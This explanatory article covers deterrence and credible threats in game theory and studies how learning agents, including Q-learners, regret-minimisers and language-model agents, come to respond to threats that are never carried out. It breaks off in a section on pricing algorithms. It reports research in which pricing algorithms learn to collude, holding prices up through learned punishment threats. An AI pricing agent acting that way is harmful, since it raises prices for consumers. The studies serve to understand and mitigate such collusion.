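# How learned agents respond to what others would have done: threats, deterrence and cooperation

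## What does it mean to respond to what another agent would have done?

Deterrence means that someone refrains from an action because of how another would respond to it. A shop doesn't lower its prices because a rival would match any cut, and an army stays behind a border because the neighbour would fight. When deterrence works, the response never happens, but the prospect of it still shapes what everybody does. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has had a worked-out account of deterrence since the 1960s, at least for players who reason without error.

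Software agents that learn now set prices, play games against one another and, in the case of language models, simulate negotiations and military crises. It is not settled whether such agents can respond to what another agent would have done, or how an observer could tell. An agent that learns from experience learns from what happened, but nobody carries out a threat that works. Both questions concern deterrence, which here means that an agent holds back from an action because of how another would respond to it.

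### A market with one firm in it

Economists often explain the idea with an entry game. An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and another firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either fight a price war, which leaves both firms at −1, or accommodate the entrant and share the market, which gives each firm 1. In the table, the entrant's payoff comes first.

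| | Incumbent fights any entry | Incumbent accommodates any entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The columns are policies. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in every situation, including those it never meets. Game theorists mostly call this a "strategy", which Bonanno (2015), in an open-access textbook, defines as a complete, contingent plan. Bonanno offers several justifications for including a plan for entry even when no entry comes: a player might slip and reach a situation she meant to avoid, she might be writing instructions for a third party, or the plan might represent what the other player believes she would do. The last interpretation is the most useful for deterrence. The entrant weighs what it thinks the incumbent would do, so the incumbent's plan for entry can affect the market even if nobody ever enters.

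A situation is on-path if it occurs when all agents follow their policies, and off-path if it would occur only when some agent departs from its policy, which is called a deviation. If the entrant's policy is to stay out, the price war is off-path. A threat is a plan to harm another agent if it acts in a certain way. An incumbent whose policy is to fight entry therefore threatens the entrant even if it never announces that policy.

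A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given the policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by switching alone (Apt and Simon, 2022, *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*). Entry met with accommodation is an equilibrium, because the entrant would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out and the incumbent would drop from 1 to −1 by fighting. Staying out against an incumbent that would fight is also an equilibrium. The entrant would drop from 0 to −1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, because it never has to act on the plan. The other two cells are not equilibria, because in each the entrant would gain by switching. Leaving aside policies that randomise, the game therefore has two equilibrium outcomes.

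The threat can deter entry even if the entrant isn't certain the incumbent will fight. If the entrant thinks the incumbent will fight with probability q, it expects entering to be worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, so it does best to stay out whenever q is above one half.

### Empty threats

If the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent gets −1 by fighting and 1 by not fighting, so it does better by dropping its plan to fight. Bonanno calls this plan an incredible threat and argues that the entrant should ignore it. A threat is credible if the agent would carry it out when the condition came about, either because doing so would then be in its interest or because a commitment binds it.

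Reinhard Selten built the requirement into the definition of equilibrium in 1965. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onwards, including points that the players never reach. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, so every agent would also best-respond off-path. In the entry game, the only subgame smaller than the whole game starts just after entry and contains only the incumbent's decision. Fighting is not a best response there, so the equilibrium in which the incumbent accommodates entry is subgame-perfect, but the one in which the threat of fighting deters entry is not.

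The usual way to find subgame-perfect equilibria is backward induction, which starts from the last decisions, picks the best action for whoever moves there, then does the same for the decisions before them, treating the later choices as given. Apt and Simon prove that in finite games where everyone sees all earlier moves, this procedure finds all and only these equilibria if ties are broken in every possible way.

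We can reach the same conclusion by letting players make mistakes. Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by accident with a small probability ε. Planning to fight then gives the incumbent an average payoff 2ε lower than planning to accommodate. If the entrant never made mistakes, the two plans would give the same payoff, but any chance of accidental entry, however small, makes planning to fight worse.

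Empty threats can support many different Nash equilibria. Apt and Simon discuss the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes to keep some whole-number percentage of a good and the other accepts or rejects, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Any split can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, because the responder can plan to reject every greedier proposal. Subgame perfection, a standard for which threats a payoff-maximising agent ought to believe, leaves only two equilibria, in which the proposer keeps 100 or 99 percent. Yet Apt and Simon also note that people in experiments do not often play equilibria of either sort. Subgame perfection therefore describes people poorly, and there is no reason to assume in advance that it describes trained software any better.

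### What repetition adds

An incumbent might fight one entrant to frighten off later ones. Selten examined that too, in a game about a chain store with branches in several towns. A different potential entrant decides in each town in turn whether to compete, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. In Bonanno's version, the store makes $5 million in a town that nobody enters, $2 million where it shares the market, and nothing where it fights. With two towns, the store could tell the first entrant that fighting pays, because fighting now and scaring off the second entrant would bring $5 million in total, while sharing both markets would bring only $4 million.

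Reputation gives the store no reason to fight if everyone knows which town is last. In the last town the store has no later entrants to deter, so it will accommodate there, whatever it did before. The last entrant knows this and enters even if the store fought in the first town. With two towns, fighting in the first therefore earns the store 0 + 2, while accommodating earns it 2 + 2, so it won't fight. The same reasoning applies to any number of towns. Bonanno says the reputation argument works only if some of the players are uncertain about something.

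Removing the known ending also works, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other does. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds does not help sustain cooperation. The review article *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the general result that if the one-round game has a single Nash equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated game is to play it in every round.

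Now let the game go on indefinitely, and let each player weight every further round by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reads δ as the probability that the interaction continues for another round, which is probably the easiest way to think of it. Suppose both players follow permanent retaliation, also called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns

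3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting, and the denominator is the gap between the temptation payoff and the punishment payoff. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter defection.

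This punishment is credible, unlike the incumbent's price war, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect from then on. Against such an opponent, defecting earns 1 a round and cooperating earns 0, so retaliation is itself a best response. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) checks this with the one-step deviation principle, which requires showing only that no player can gain by deviating once, after any history. Its condition for subgame perfection is r + δ − 1 ≥ 0, where r is the payoff from mutual cooperation, scaled so that mutual defection earns 0 and lone defection earns 1. Here r is 1/2, which gives the same threshold, δ ≥ 1/2.

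Two players who follow these policies cooperate forever, so the retaliation stays off-path and their record contains no punishment. According to a family of results known as the folk theorem, threats of this kind can sustain almost any feasible outcome among sufficiently patient players, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. These outcomes include lopsided splits as well as cooperation.

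There is some dispute over whether permanent retaliation is credible. Ismail (2022), in *Credible equilibrium*, a short preliminary draft, objects that the punisher also hurts itself, because it now gets 1 a round even though the continuation game is identical to the one in which it was getting 3. Under Ismail's stricter definition, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at any discount factor. The stricter definition agrees with subgame perfection in games like the entry game, where players move in turn and see everything. The objection seems strongest for agents that can talk after a defection and agree to start afresh, and weaker for agents that execute a fixed policy.

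*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives a contrasting result. It considers a player who follows permanent retaliation with the same probability after every history, and so cannot choose to defect only in the last round. Cooperation can then survive even when the last round is known, provided that enough rounds remain for the punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting. With the payoffs used here, three rounds are enough. This restriction would be strange for a perfect reasoner, but it is less strange for a trained network because its behaviour in one situation tends to carry over to similar ones.

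### How an agent comes to know of a response

So far we have assumed that the players know one another's policies. Learned agents have to get that knowledge from somewhere, and the source matters.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Many such programs keep value estimates, which are running guesses at how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally explores by trying an action that looks worse, to learn the consequences. An entrant built this way doesn't need a theory of the incumbent. If it enters and meets a price war, its estimate for entering falls, and it may stay out from then on. The estimate reflects how the incumbent behaved during training, and it can stay low after that behaviour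 changes. How long it stays low depends on the learning dynamics.

A language-model agent can respond to a threat without having experienced it. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program describes a situation to it in words and carries out the action it writes back. Anyone, including the incumbent, can tell such an agent that the incumbent will fight, and the agent may then hold back in its very first game, before any price war. The weakness is that an incumbent has every reason to announce a fight whether or not it would go through with one.

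An agent may also infer the response. It could use backward induction, working out from the incumbent's payoffs what the incumbent will want to do once entry has happened. It could predict the response from how the incumbent has behaved elsewhere. If the incumbent is a program, the entrant might read its code. Inference can expose an empty threat before anyone tests it, but only if the agent's beliefs about the other are right.

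Actual agents mix these sources. A language model has presumably read about many price wars, so even its reaction to a bare announcement draws on something like experience. The distinction is still useful because the sources fail in different ways. Experience becomes outdated when the other agent changes, and trusting announcements gives other agents a reason to bluff.

### Telling deterrence from its look-alikes

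An entrant might stay out for a hundred rounds because the prospect of a fight deters it. It might also stay out because it never tried entering during training, so its value estimate for entry is still the initial number the programmer set. A language model might stay out because it avoids anything that sounds like conflict, or because most entrants in its training text stayed out. The record is the same in every case, with the entrant getting 0 and the incumbent getting 2 in each round.

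One practical way to separate them is to hold realised play fixed, change only what the other agent would do off-path, let the agent learn of the change or tell it, and see whether its behaviour changes. In the entry game, this means comparing two incumbents with identical histories and no past entry, one of which would fight an entrant while the other would accommodate it. A deterred entrant stays out against the first and enters against the second. If it stays out against both, either the threat of a fight was not what kept it out or it never learned how the incumbents differ.

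That second possibility is easy to overlook. An agent that learns only from the results of its own actions and has stopped entering will never discover that the incumbent has become peaceful. Unless the experimenter forces some entries or leaves room for exploration, a null result means little.

Positive results also need care, because a language model told that the incumbent "will fight" might react to the hostile word and ignore the payoffs. One check is to describe a fight in which the entrant loses nothing. A finer check uses the threshold worked out earlier. As the probability of a fight rises from 0 to 1, a payoff-maximising entrant should switch from entering to staying out at one half. If it loses 3 in a price war instead of 1, it should switch at one quarter. An agent whose switching point moves this way is responding to consequences.

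An agent can pass this test and still be gullible. An entrant that believes every announcement will stay out whenever the incumbent announces a fight and enter whenever it announces peace. To test whether the agent can tell credible threats from empty ones, an experimenter has to keep the announcement fixed and vary the incumbent's payoffs, so that fighting is sometimes in the incumbent's interest and sometimes not.

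### Counterfactuals in causal games

Claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently are called counterfactuals. Causal models are the standard tool for analysing them. A causal model combines a diagram, whose arrows show which variables directly influence others, with rules for working out what follows when someone sets a variable from outside. Ordinary causal models don't include agents who revise their plans when something changes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal models to include such agents.

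Their causal games include a variable for each decision and another for the policy, or rule, behind it. An arrow from one agent's policy to another's means that the second agent chooses its policy in light of the first's. Agents can take an intervention into account if it comes before they settle on their policies, but not if it comes after.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a worker who may go to university and a firm whose automated hiring system sees only the worker's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy, which are equally likely. If someone sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the hiring rule stays the same. If the firm instead knows that a fair coin flip decides whether the worker studies, it also knows that a degree is unrelated to diligence. Its best rule is then to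 offer everybody a job, and the worker can expect 4.25, which is 5 minus an expected study cost of 0.75.

We can use the same distinction to state the working test formally. In one equilibrium of the entry game, the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight if it entered. If we replace the incumbent's rule with accommodation after both firms have fixed their policies, the entrant still stays out and the payoffs are still 0 and 2. If we replace it before the entrant chooses, the entrant enters and both firms get 1. The difference between these two results is the deterrent effect of the threat.

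Causal games can also show what would have happened if the entrant had entered, given that it stayed out. One updates on the observed play, changes the entrant's move to entry, and computes the result. The update depends on what one assumes about the players. If they play some Nash equilibrium, staying out implies that the incumbent would have fought with probability at least one half, so the entrant's expected payoff from entering would have been zero or less. If they play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the entrant always enters, and the question has no answer because it assumes that the entrant stayed out.

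Trained agents need not play either. Hammond and colleagues require the modeller to assume how agents choose their policies, and they allow many such assumptions, including that agents are imperfect and settle for a good enough result. A learned agent's policy comes from its training procedure instead, and we have to find out by experiment whether training makes the entrant's policy depend on a plan that the incumbent never uses.

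## How can training teach a response to something that never happens?

Once price wars have taught an entrant to stay out, the price wars stop. The entrant then gets no more evidence about whether the incumbent would fight, and the incumbent gets none about whether fighting is profitable. The entry game is small enough that we can work out by hand what happens next.

Q-learning is the simplest method to try. A Q-learner keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation, and after each attempt it moves the estimate for the action it took a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward it received. Suppose both firms learn this way, every estimate starts at 0, and the fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.1. The game ends after one entry decision, so there is no later reward to count.

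Each firm's two estimates start tied at 0. Suppose the entrant enters and the incumbent fights, so that each gets −1. The entrant's estimate for entering becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0) = −0.1. Its estimate for staying out is still 0, so from now on it stays out. But the incumbent's estimate for fighting has also dropped to −0.1, while its estimate for accommodating is still 0, so it would accommodate if the entrant came back.

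The entrant therefore stays out because of a fight that the incumbent would not repeat. Strictly speaking, this is no longer deterrence, since the entrant isn't responding to anything the incumbent would now do. Later rounds don't correct the mistake, because the entrant keeps getting 0 for staying out and the incumbent keeps getting 2 without making a decision, so no estimate changes.

A single exploratory entry ends the false peace. The incumbent accommodates, the entrant gets 1, and the entrant's estimate for entering rises to −0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.01. That is above 0, so the entrant enters from then on. If it explores by entering once in a hundred rounds on average, the false peace lasts about a hundred rounds.

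A longer history of price wars would not help the incumbent much. The entrant's estimate can't fall below −1, and seven peaceful entries in a row will lift it from −1 to above 0. By contrast, an entrant that averages over all its past entries would need more than a thousand peaceful entries after a thousand fights before entering looked worthwhile.

### A race between entry and fighting

The result of the Q-learning example depends on how the first ties happen to break. Replicator dynamics remove this luck by modeling large populations instead of two individuals. An action's share of its population grows when it earns more than the population's average and shrinks when it earns less. Biologists use these equations to model natural selection, and economists also use them as a rough description of trial-and-error learning.

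Let p be the share of entrants that enter and q the share of incumbents that would fight. As before, entering earns 1 − 2q on average, and planning to fight earns 2p less than planning to accommodate. The shares therefore change at the rates

p′ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

q′ = −2p q(1 − q).

The share of incumbents who would fight never rises. It falls quickly when entry is common and barely falls when entry is rare. Entry becomes less common as long as more than half of the incumbents would fight, and more common once fewer than half would. The outcome therefore depends on whether entry dies out before the share who would fight drops below half.

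Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that (1 − p)/√(q(1 − q)) stays constant along every path. Starting from p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, the constant is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. When p reaches 0, the expression becomes 1/√(q(1 − q)), which equals 2.67 at q ≈ 0.83, so entry dies out while 83 percent of incumbents would still fight. Starting from p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the constant is only about 1.67. Entry can't die out on this path, because 1/√(q(1 − q)) is never less than 2. Fighting falls below one half while a sixth of the entrants are still entering, and entry then takes over. With q starting at 0.9, entry dies out if p starts below 0.4 and takes over if p starts above it.

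In the population where entry died out, the surviving threat is as empty as it was at the start. Some incumbents gave it up while entrants were still testing it, and the others kept it because the entrants stopped.

### What exploration does to a threat

Now suppose that some entrants keep entering to explore, which holds p at a small value ε. The share of fighters then falls at the rate 2εq(1 − q). It takes about 0.8/ε units of time to fall from 0.83 to one half, which is 80 units if ε is 0.01 and 800 if ε is 0.001. Less frequent exploration delays the end of the threat but doesn't prevent it.

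The outcome depends on the total amount of exploration, which is the rate multiplied by the time and equals 0.8 in both cases. Many training schedules reduce exploration towards zero, and if they do so fast enough to keep the total below 0.8, the empty threat remains when training ends. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) make the related claim that high prices last among simulated pricing agents with fading exploration because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

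Jehiel and Samet (2000), in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, study games in which players take turns and see every earlier move. Each player values a move at the average payoff from all the rounds in which it made that move. It usually picks the move with the highest value, but with a small fixed probability it picks at random. Jehiel and Samet prove that if the game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, then with probability 1 everybody eventually plays it in every round, apart from the random moves. The players don't need to know the payoffs, or even how many other players there are.

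We can see why in the entry game. The entrant sometimes enters to explore, so the incumbent keeps having to choose between fighting and accommodating. It learns that fighting earns −1 and accommodating earns 1, and it settles on accommodating. Entering then earns the entrant about 1 each time, so its average payoff from entering eventually rises above 0. The agents learn from experience the same answer that backward induction gives, and in the same order, with the incumbent's choice settled before the entrant's.

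The guarantee does not hold without exploration. Jehiel and Samet also consider players that value a move at its latest payoff and always pick the move with the highest value. If no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes, play settles permanently on one outcome, which depends on the starting values and can be any outcome of the game. In the entry game, the result can be a price war in every round if both firms' estimates for the alternatives start low enough.

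So far only the entrant has explored. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies what happens when the agents making the threat are noisy too, using a small ultimatum game with the same structure as the entry game. A proposer can make a high offer, which gives both sides 2, or a low one. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses it, both get nothing. Refusing corresponds to fighting, and it deters low offers if responders refuse them more than a third of the time.

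Gale and colleagues added noise to the replicator dynamics by having a small share of each population choose between their options with equal probability. Noise among proposers means that some low offers are always made, which gradually makes responders less willing to refuse, as in the entry game. Noise among responders pulls them towards an even mix of accepting and refusing, which is more than enough refusal to deter low offers. If responders are more than 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, there is a stable state in which nearly all proposers make high offers and the threat of refusal persists. At lower ratios, only the subgame-perfect equilibrium survives. Both results hold for arbitrarily small noise, because they depend only on the ratio.

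This result does not carry over to the entry game with its original payoffs, because an even mix leaves the entrant exactly on the borderline between entering and staying out. Noise among incumbents therefore can't protect the threat. It can protect a more severe one. If a price war costs the entrant 3 instead of 1, a one-quarter chance of a fight is enough to deter it. The same calculation then gives a critical ratio of 2 + √3 ≈ 3.7, above which there is a stable state where between 37 and 50 percent of incumbents would fight. Gale and colleagues also note that the result depends on what noisy agents do. If most of them refuse, refusals can persist even where an even mix would be too weak to sustain them.

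Gale and colleagues suggest that responders are noisier because agents take less care over decisions that matter less, and near the subgame-perfect equilibrium a responder's choice hardly affects its payoff. They tested this in a larger version of the game, with 40 units to divide, by letting each population's noise depend on how much its choices affected its payoff. The subgame-perfect offer is 1 unit, but from an even spread of starting strategies, proposers ended up offering 9 under every reported setting of the noise parameters. Gale and colleagues warn against reading much into the number 9, which changes with the kind of noise.

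This argument may not apply to trained software, because a designer sets the exploration rate, often the same one for every agent. A neural network's behaviour may still drift in a similar way by accident. If entry is rare, few updates train the incumbent's response to it, and updates meant for other situations can shift that response. It is hard to say in advance whether this drift would favour fighting or accommodating.

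Another simulation from the same paper shows that stopping training too early can make a threat look stable when it isn't. With noise of 0.01 among proposers and 0.001 among responders, offers quickly reached 9 and the population shares stopped changing in their first five decimal places. By the time the shares were steady to fifteen decimal places, the usual offer had fallen to 3.

### Punishments that are worth carrying out

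Trial and error tends to expose empty threats if it goes on for long enough, and arguably it should. Exploration need not destroy credible threats, because in a repeated game retaliation can be a best response even after a deviation. But learners may not find a policy that retaliates in this way.

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that punishment policies can at least be stable under learning. Their agents choose actions based on the last few rounds. The theorem covers strict subgame-perfect equilibria, in which any departure from its policy would leave an agent worse off, off-path as well as on-path. If Q-learners start with estimates close enough to those of such an equilibrium, and learn slowly enough, then with high probability they keep to its policies for ever. For patient agents, these equilibria can come close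 to any outcome that the folk theorem supports with non-randomised punishments.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms are prone to discover these equilibria, but their theorem shows only that agents starting close to one stay near it. They leave open how large the region around each equilibrium is, and so how likely an untrained agent is to land in it.

The result is weaker for learners that directly adjust the probabilities of their actions to raise expected reward. These learners converge either to the equilibrium or to a policy that matches it in every situation that actually occurs. Two policies that differ only after histories with zero probability earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour either one. An observer therefore can't tell whether the learners would still retaliate just by seeing that their play and rewards have settled.

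*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that does start from uncooperative agents. The agents remember only the last round, and both players use the same table of estimates. Three policies are then self-consistent, meaning that an agent facing a copy of itself would have no reason to change: always defecting, permanent retaliation, and Pavlov. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is not one of them. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If one of two Pavlov players defects alone, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating.

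Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round, so it deters defection only if the payoffs are favourable. The gain from defecting once has to be smaller than δ times the loss from the round of mutual defection that follows. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the gain is 5 − 3 = 2 and the loss is 3 − 1 = 2, so no δ below 1 is enough, although permanent retaliation works when δ is at least 1/2. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, the gain would be 1 and the loss 3, and Pavlov would work for any δ above 1/3.

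Suppose the agents play that version of the game with δ = 0.6 and begin by always defecting. Bertrand and colleagues require optimistic starting estimates, so the table overrates some actions the agents aren't taking. Mutual defection for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Suppose the table's estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is 4. As the agents go on defecting, their estimate for defecting sinks towards 2.5, and when it falls below 4 they try cooperating. Because they share a table, they switch in the same round, and each gets 4.

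The agents don't keep cooperating at first, because their table still gives a higher value to defecting after mutual cooperation. They alternate between cooperating and defecting, which is worth about 5.3 counted from a round of defection. If the table's value for continued cooperation is higher than that, say 8, the estimate for going back to defecting eventually falls below it, and the agents cooperate from then on.

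In this version, without exploration, the agents always make the same move, so neither ever sees a lone defection. The final policy still includes a credible punishment, defecting after a lone defection, because the agents defected after everything in the original table and training never changed that entry. Bertrand and colleagues also prove convergence to Pavlov with a small amount of exploration, in which case lone defections do occur and the agents update their estimates for what follows. Sharing one table still makes the problem easier than it would be for two separate learners, which could start cooperating at different times and exploit each other in between.

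Too much exploration by the other player makes punishment impossible to learn. A rival that moves at random cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. With the original payoffs, cooperating against it earns 1.5 a round on average and defecting earns 3, and a defection has no effect on what the rival does next. Bertrand and colleagues state that, for their agents, always defecting is the only self-consistent policy if play is uniformly random. Frick (2026) argues similarly about firms in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. The best response to a rival with random prices can't be collusive, because such a rival offers no scope for punishment.

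Exploring some of the time weakens the rival's threat. If the rival follows its retaliatory policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise moves at random, a defection affects its next move only with probability 1 − η. An agent needs to try deviations to learn that they lead to punishment, but its rival has to explore rarely enough for the punishment to show up in the agent's rewards. These needs conflict when both agents explore on the same schedule.

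Frick uses this conflict to explain why Q-learners take so long in the standard pricing simulation. Each firm's table has 3,375 entries. A firm exploring uniformly could visit each entry 20 times on average in 67,500 periods. The simulated firms need about a million periods because they can learn to collude only in stretches when they mostly stop exploring.

What agents learn also depends on what they can observe. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, analyses firms that choose quantities and observe a summary of the past, called the state. He shows that the policies they learn in the long run correspond to stable resting points of a differential equation. If the state is only last period's price, the firms can learn ordinary competition, subject to a condition on the payoffs. Possnig also constructs a richer state under which they never learn ordinary competition, but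 may learn to produce little at one value of the state and to punish with high output at another.

His model assumes that every state keeps recurring whatever policies the firms follow. Punishment phases therefore happen occasionally even when nobody has deviated, so the firms keep experiencing them. This assumption removes the difficulty this section began with. It suggests that a threat is easier to learn and keep when deterrence is imperfect and agents sometimes have to carry out the threat.

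Designers can also train agents away from equilibria sustained by threats of punishment. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, change the rewards during Q-learning so that agents no longer settle on these equilibria. They report much less collusion in simulated price and quantity competition, including price competition with neural networks.

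### Calculating what was never tried

Poker programs face the same gap in experience on a much larger scale, since a good player avoids most of the situations the game allows but still has to know what they are worth. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, calculates these values. In the basic form, the program holds the whole game, or a simplified version of it, in memory and plays every side. On each pass, it visits every decision point and works out what each action would have earned against the other side's current policy. An action's regret is the running total of how much more it would have earned than the policy in use. On the next pass, the program chooses only among actions with positive regret, with probability proportional to that regret.

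The word "counterfactual" refers to how the program weights these earnings. It assumes the player did everything possible to reach the decision point, then multiplies the earnings by the probability that the other players' actions and the cards would have made that possible.

This solves the problem for the entrant. On every pass, the program calculates the value of entering as 1 − 2q, even if the entrant has always stayed out. If the incumbent switches to accommodation, the entrant's regret for not entering grows until it enters, with no need for exploratory entry. An agent trained this way responds to off-path conduct, at least during training.

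The incumbent may never learn to drop an empty threat, because its regrets are weighted by p, the probability that the entrant enters, which can be zero. Suppose the incumbent begins with a regret of 2 for fighting and 0 for accommodating, while the entrant begins with an even mix. On the first pass the incumbent always fights, so entering would earn the entrant −1, and it switches to staying out. Accommodating would have earned the incumbent 2 more than fighting. This difference is multiplied by p, which was one half, so the regret for accommodating rises to 1. The incumbent now fights with probability 2/3, which is still enough to deter entry. From then on p is 0 and the incumbent's regrets never change, so the threat remains. If both sides instead begin with even mixes and no regrets, the incumbent drops the threat after one pass.

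The method's best-known guarantee, that the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, doesn't rule this out. It applies to two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the entry game is not one of these. A Nash equilibrium also places few limits on what a player plans to do in situations that arise only if an opponent blunders. If the program makes the entrant enter with a small probability on every pass, the incumbent's regrets start changing again and the threat gradually disappears, as it did under exploration.

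The method also requires knowing the rules, the payoffs and the other side's current policy, and a firm in a market rarely knows all three. Some pricing studies use a more modest version, which Frick calls "synchronous" learning. The program uses economic theory to estimate the profit it would have made at other prices and updates all those estimates together. The firm can then learn what another price would have earned in the same period, but not how its rival would have responded later.

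### Restraint that nobody sees

When a threat works, the threatened act never happens. A learner has a similar problem when another agent does something helpful that the learner can't see. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free. The driver who finds the space benefits but can't tell that someone left it free.

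Their 2026 experiment puts two agents in a grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. For both doors to open, the agent that gets to the key first has to open its own door and then drop the key for the other. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and a key on the floor looks the same whether or not the other agent has used it. An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so it has no incentive to keep it. The only difficulty is working out which actions led to the shared reward.

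Malenfant and Richards tried nine algorithms, including several designed to divide credit among cooperating agents. Agents trained with any of the nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents moving at random. With most of the specialised methods, the agents nearly stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not raise any of the retested algorithms above the random level.

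Adding each agent's own last action to its observations helped. All the agents had some memory of earlier steps, so this let an agent connect the shared reward with having dropped the key. Plain policy-gradient agents, which adjust their action probabilities towards whatever brought more reward, then did much better than random, though their success varied widely. The specialised methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards think part of the reason may be that some of them limit the size of each update, but they don't settle the question.

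They then derived a correction to the learning rule to account for the other agent's changing policy, which affects the shared reward. The version that worked best uses only the agent's own policy and made learning steadier, but it requires knowing in advance how the reward divides into individual and shared parts. LOLA, an existing method that adjusts an agent's updates for their effect on the other agent's learning, requires access to the other agent's policy instead. Its typical success rate was similar, but its training was less stable.

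The successful agents learned the giver's half of the problem because they could see their own acts of restraint and learn that restraint benefited them. The agent that finds the key doesn't have to know that anyone left it there, because picking up a key is useful wherever it came from. An entrant facing an incumbent that might fight has a harder problem. Its best action depends on what the incumbent would do, and it can't learn that from its own action history.

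## Do pricing algorithms hold prices up by threatening to punish price cuts?

Two firms that both charge high prices face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Either could earn more today by undercutting the other, but both would earn less if they kept undercutting each other. Economists call it collusion when each firm keeps its price high because the other would retaliate against a cut. They don't call high prices alone collusion, since a firm may also charge too much because it never found out that a lower price would earn it more.

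Simulated pricing algorithms are well suited to studying learned deterrence. A simple Q-learner's policy is a table that lists its next price for every situation it could face, including price cuts that never occur. Researchers can read the threat from the table, which they can't do with human managers. They can also force a price cut and watch what follows.

### Two Q-learners and fifteen prices

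Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms each sell one product at a unit cost of 1, and customers treat the products as close but imperfect substitutes. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the experiment, gives the benchmarks for this market. If the firms met only once, each would charge the competitive price of about 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 0.223. If they maximised their joint profit, each would charge the monopoly price of about 1.93 and earn 0.338 a round.

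The algorithms choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Their memory holds only the two prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and a policy lists one price for each. The discount factor is 0.95. At first the algorithms pick every price at random, and the probability of a random pick then shrinks steadily. It is still 67 percent after 100,000 rounds in the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely. Each setting has 1,000 runs, and a run normally ends when neither policy has changed for 100,000 rounds.

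Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain,

(π − 0.223)/(0.338 − 0.223),

where π is a firm's average profit once the policies have settled. The gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, it came to between 70 and 90 percent. In the main setting it was 85 percent, which puts profits about 44 percent above the competitive level. The firms ended on the same constant price in 28 percent of these runs and on different constant prices in 37 percent. In the rest, prices went round in cycles, mostly of two rounds.

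### Forcing a price cut

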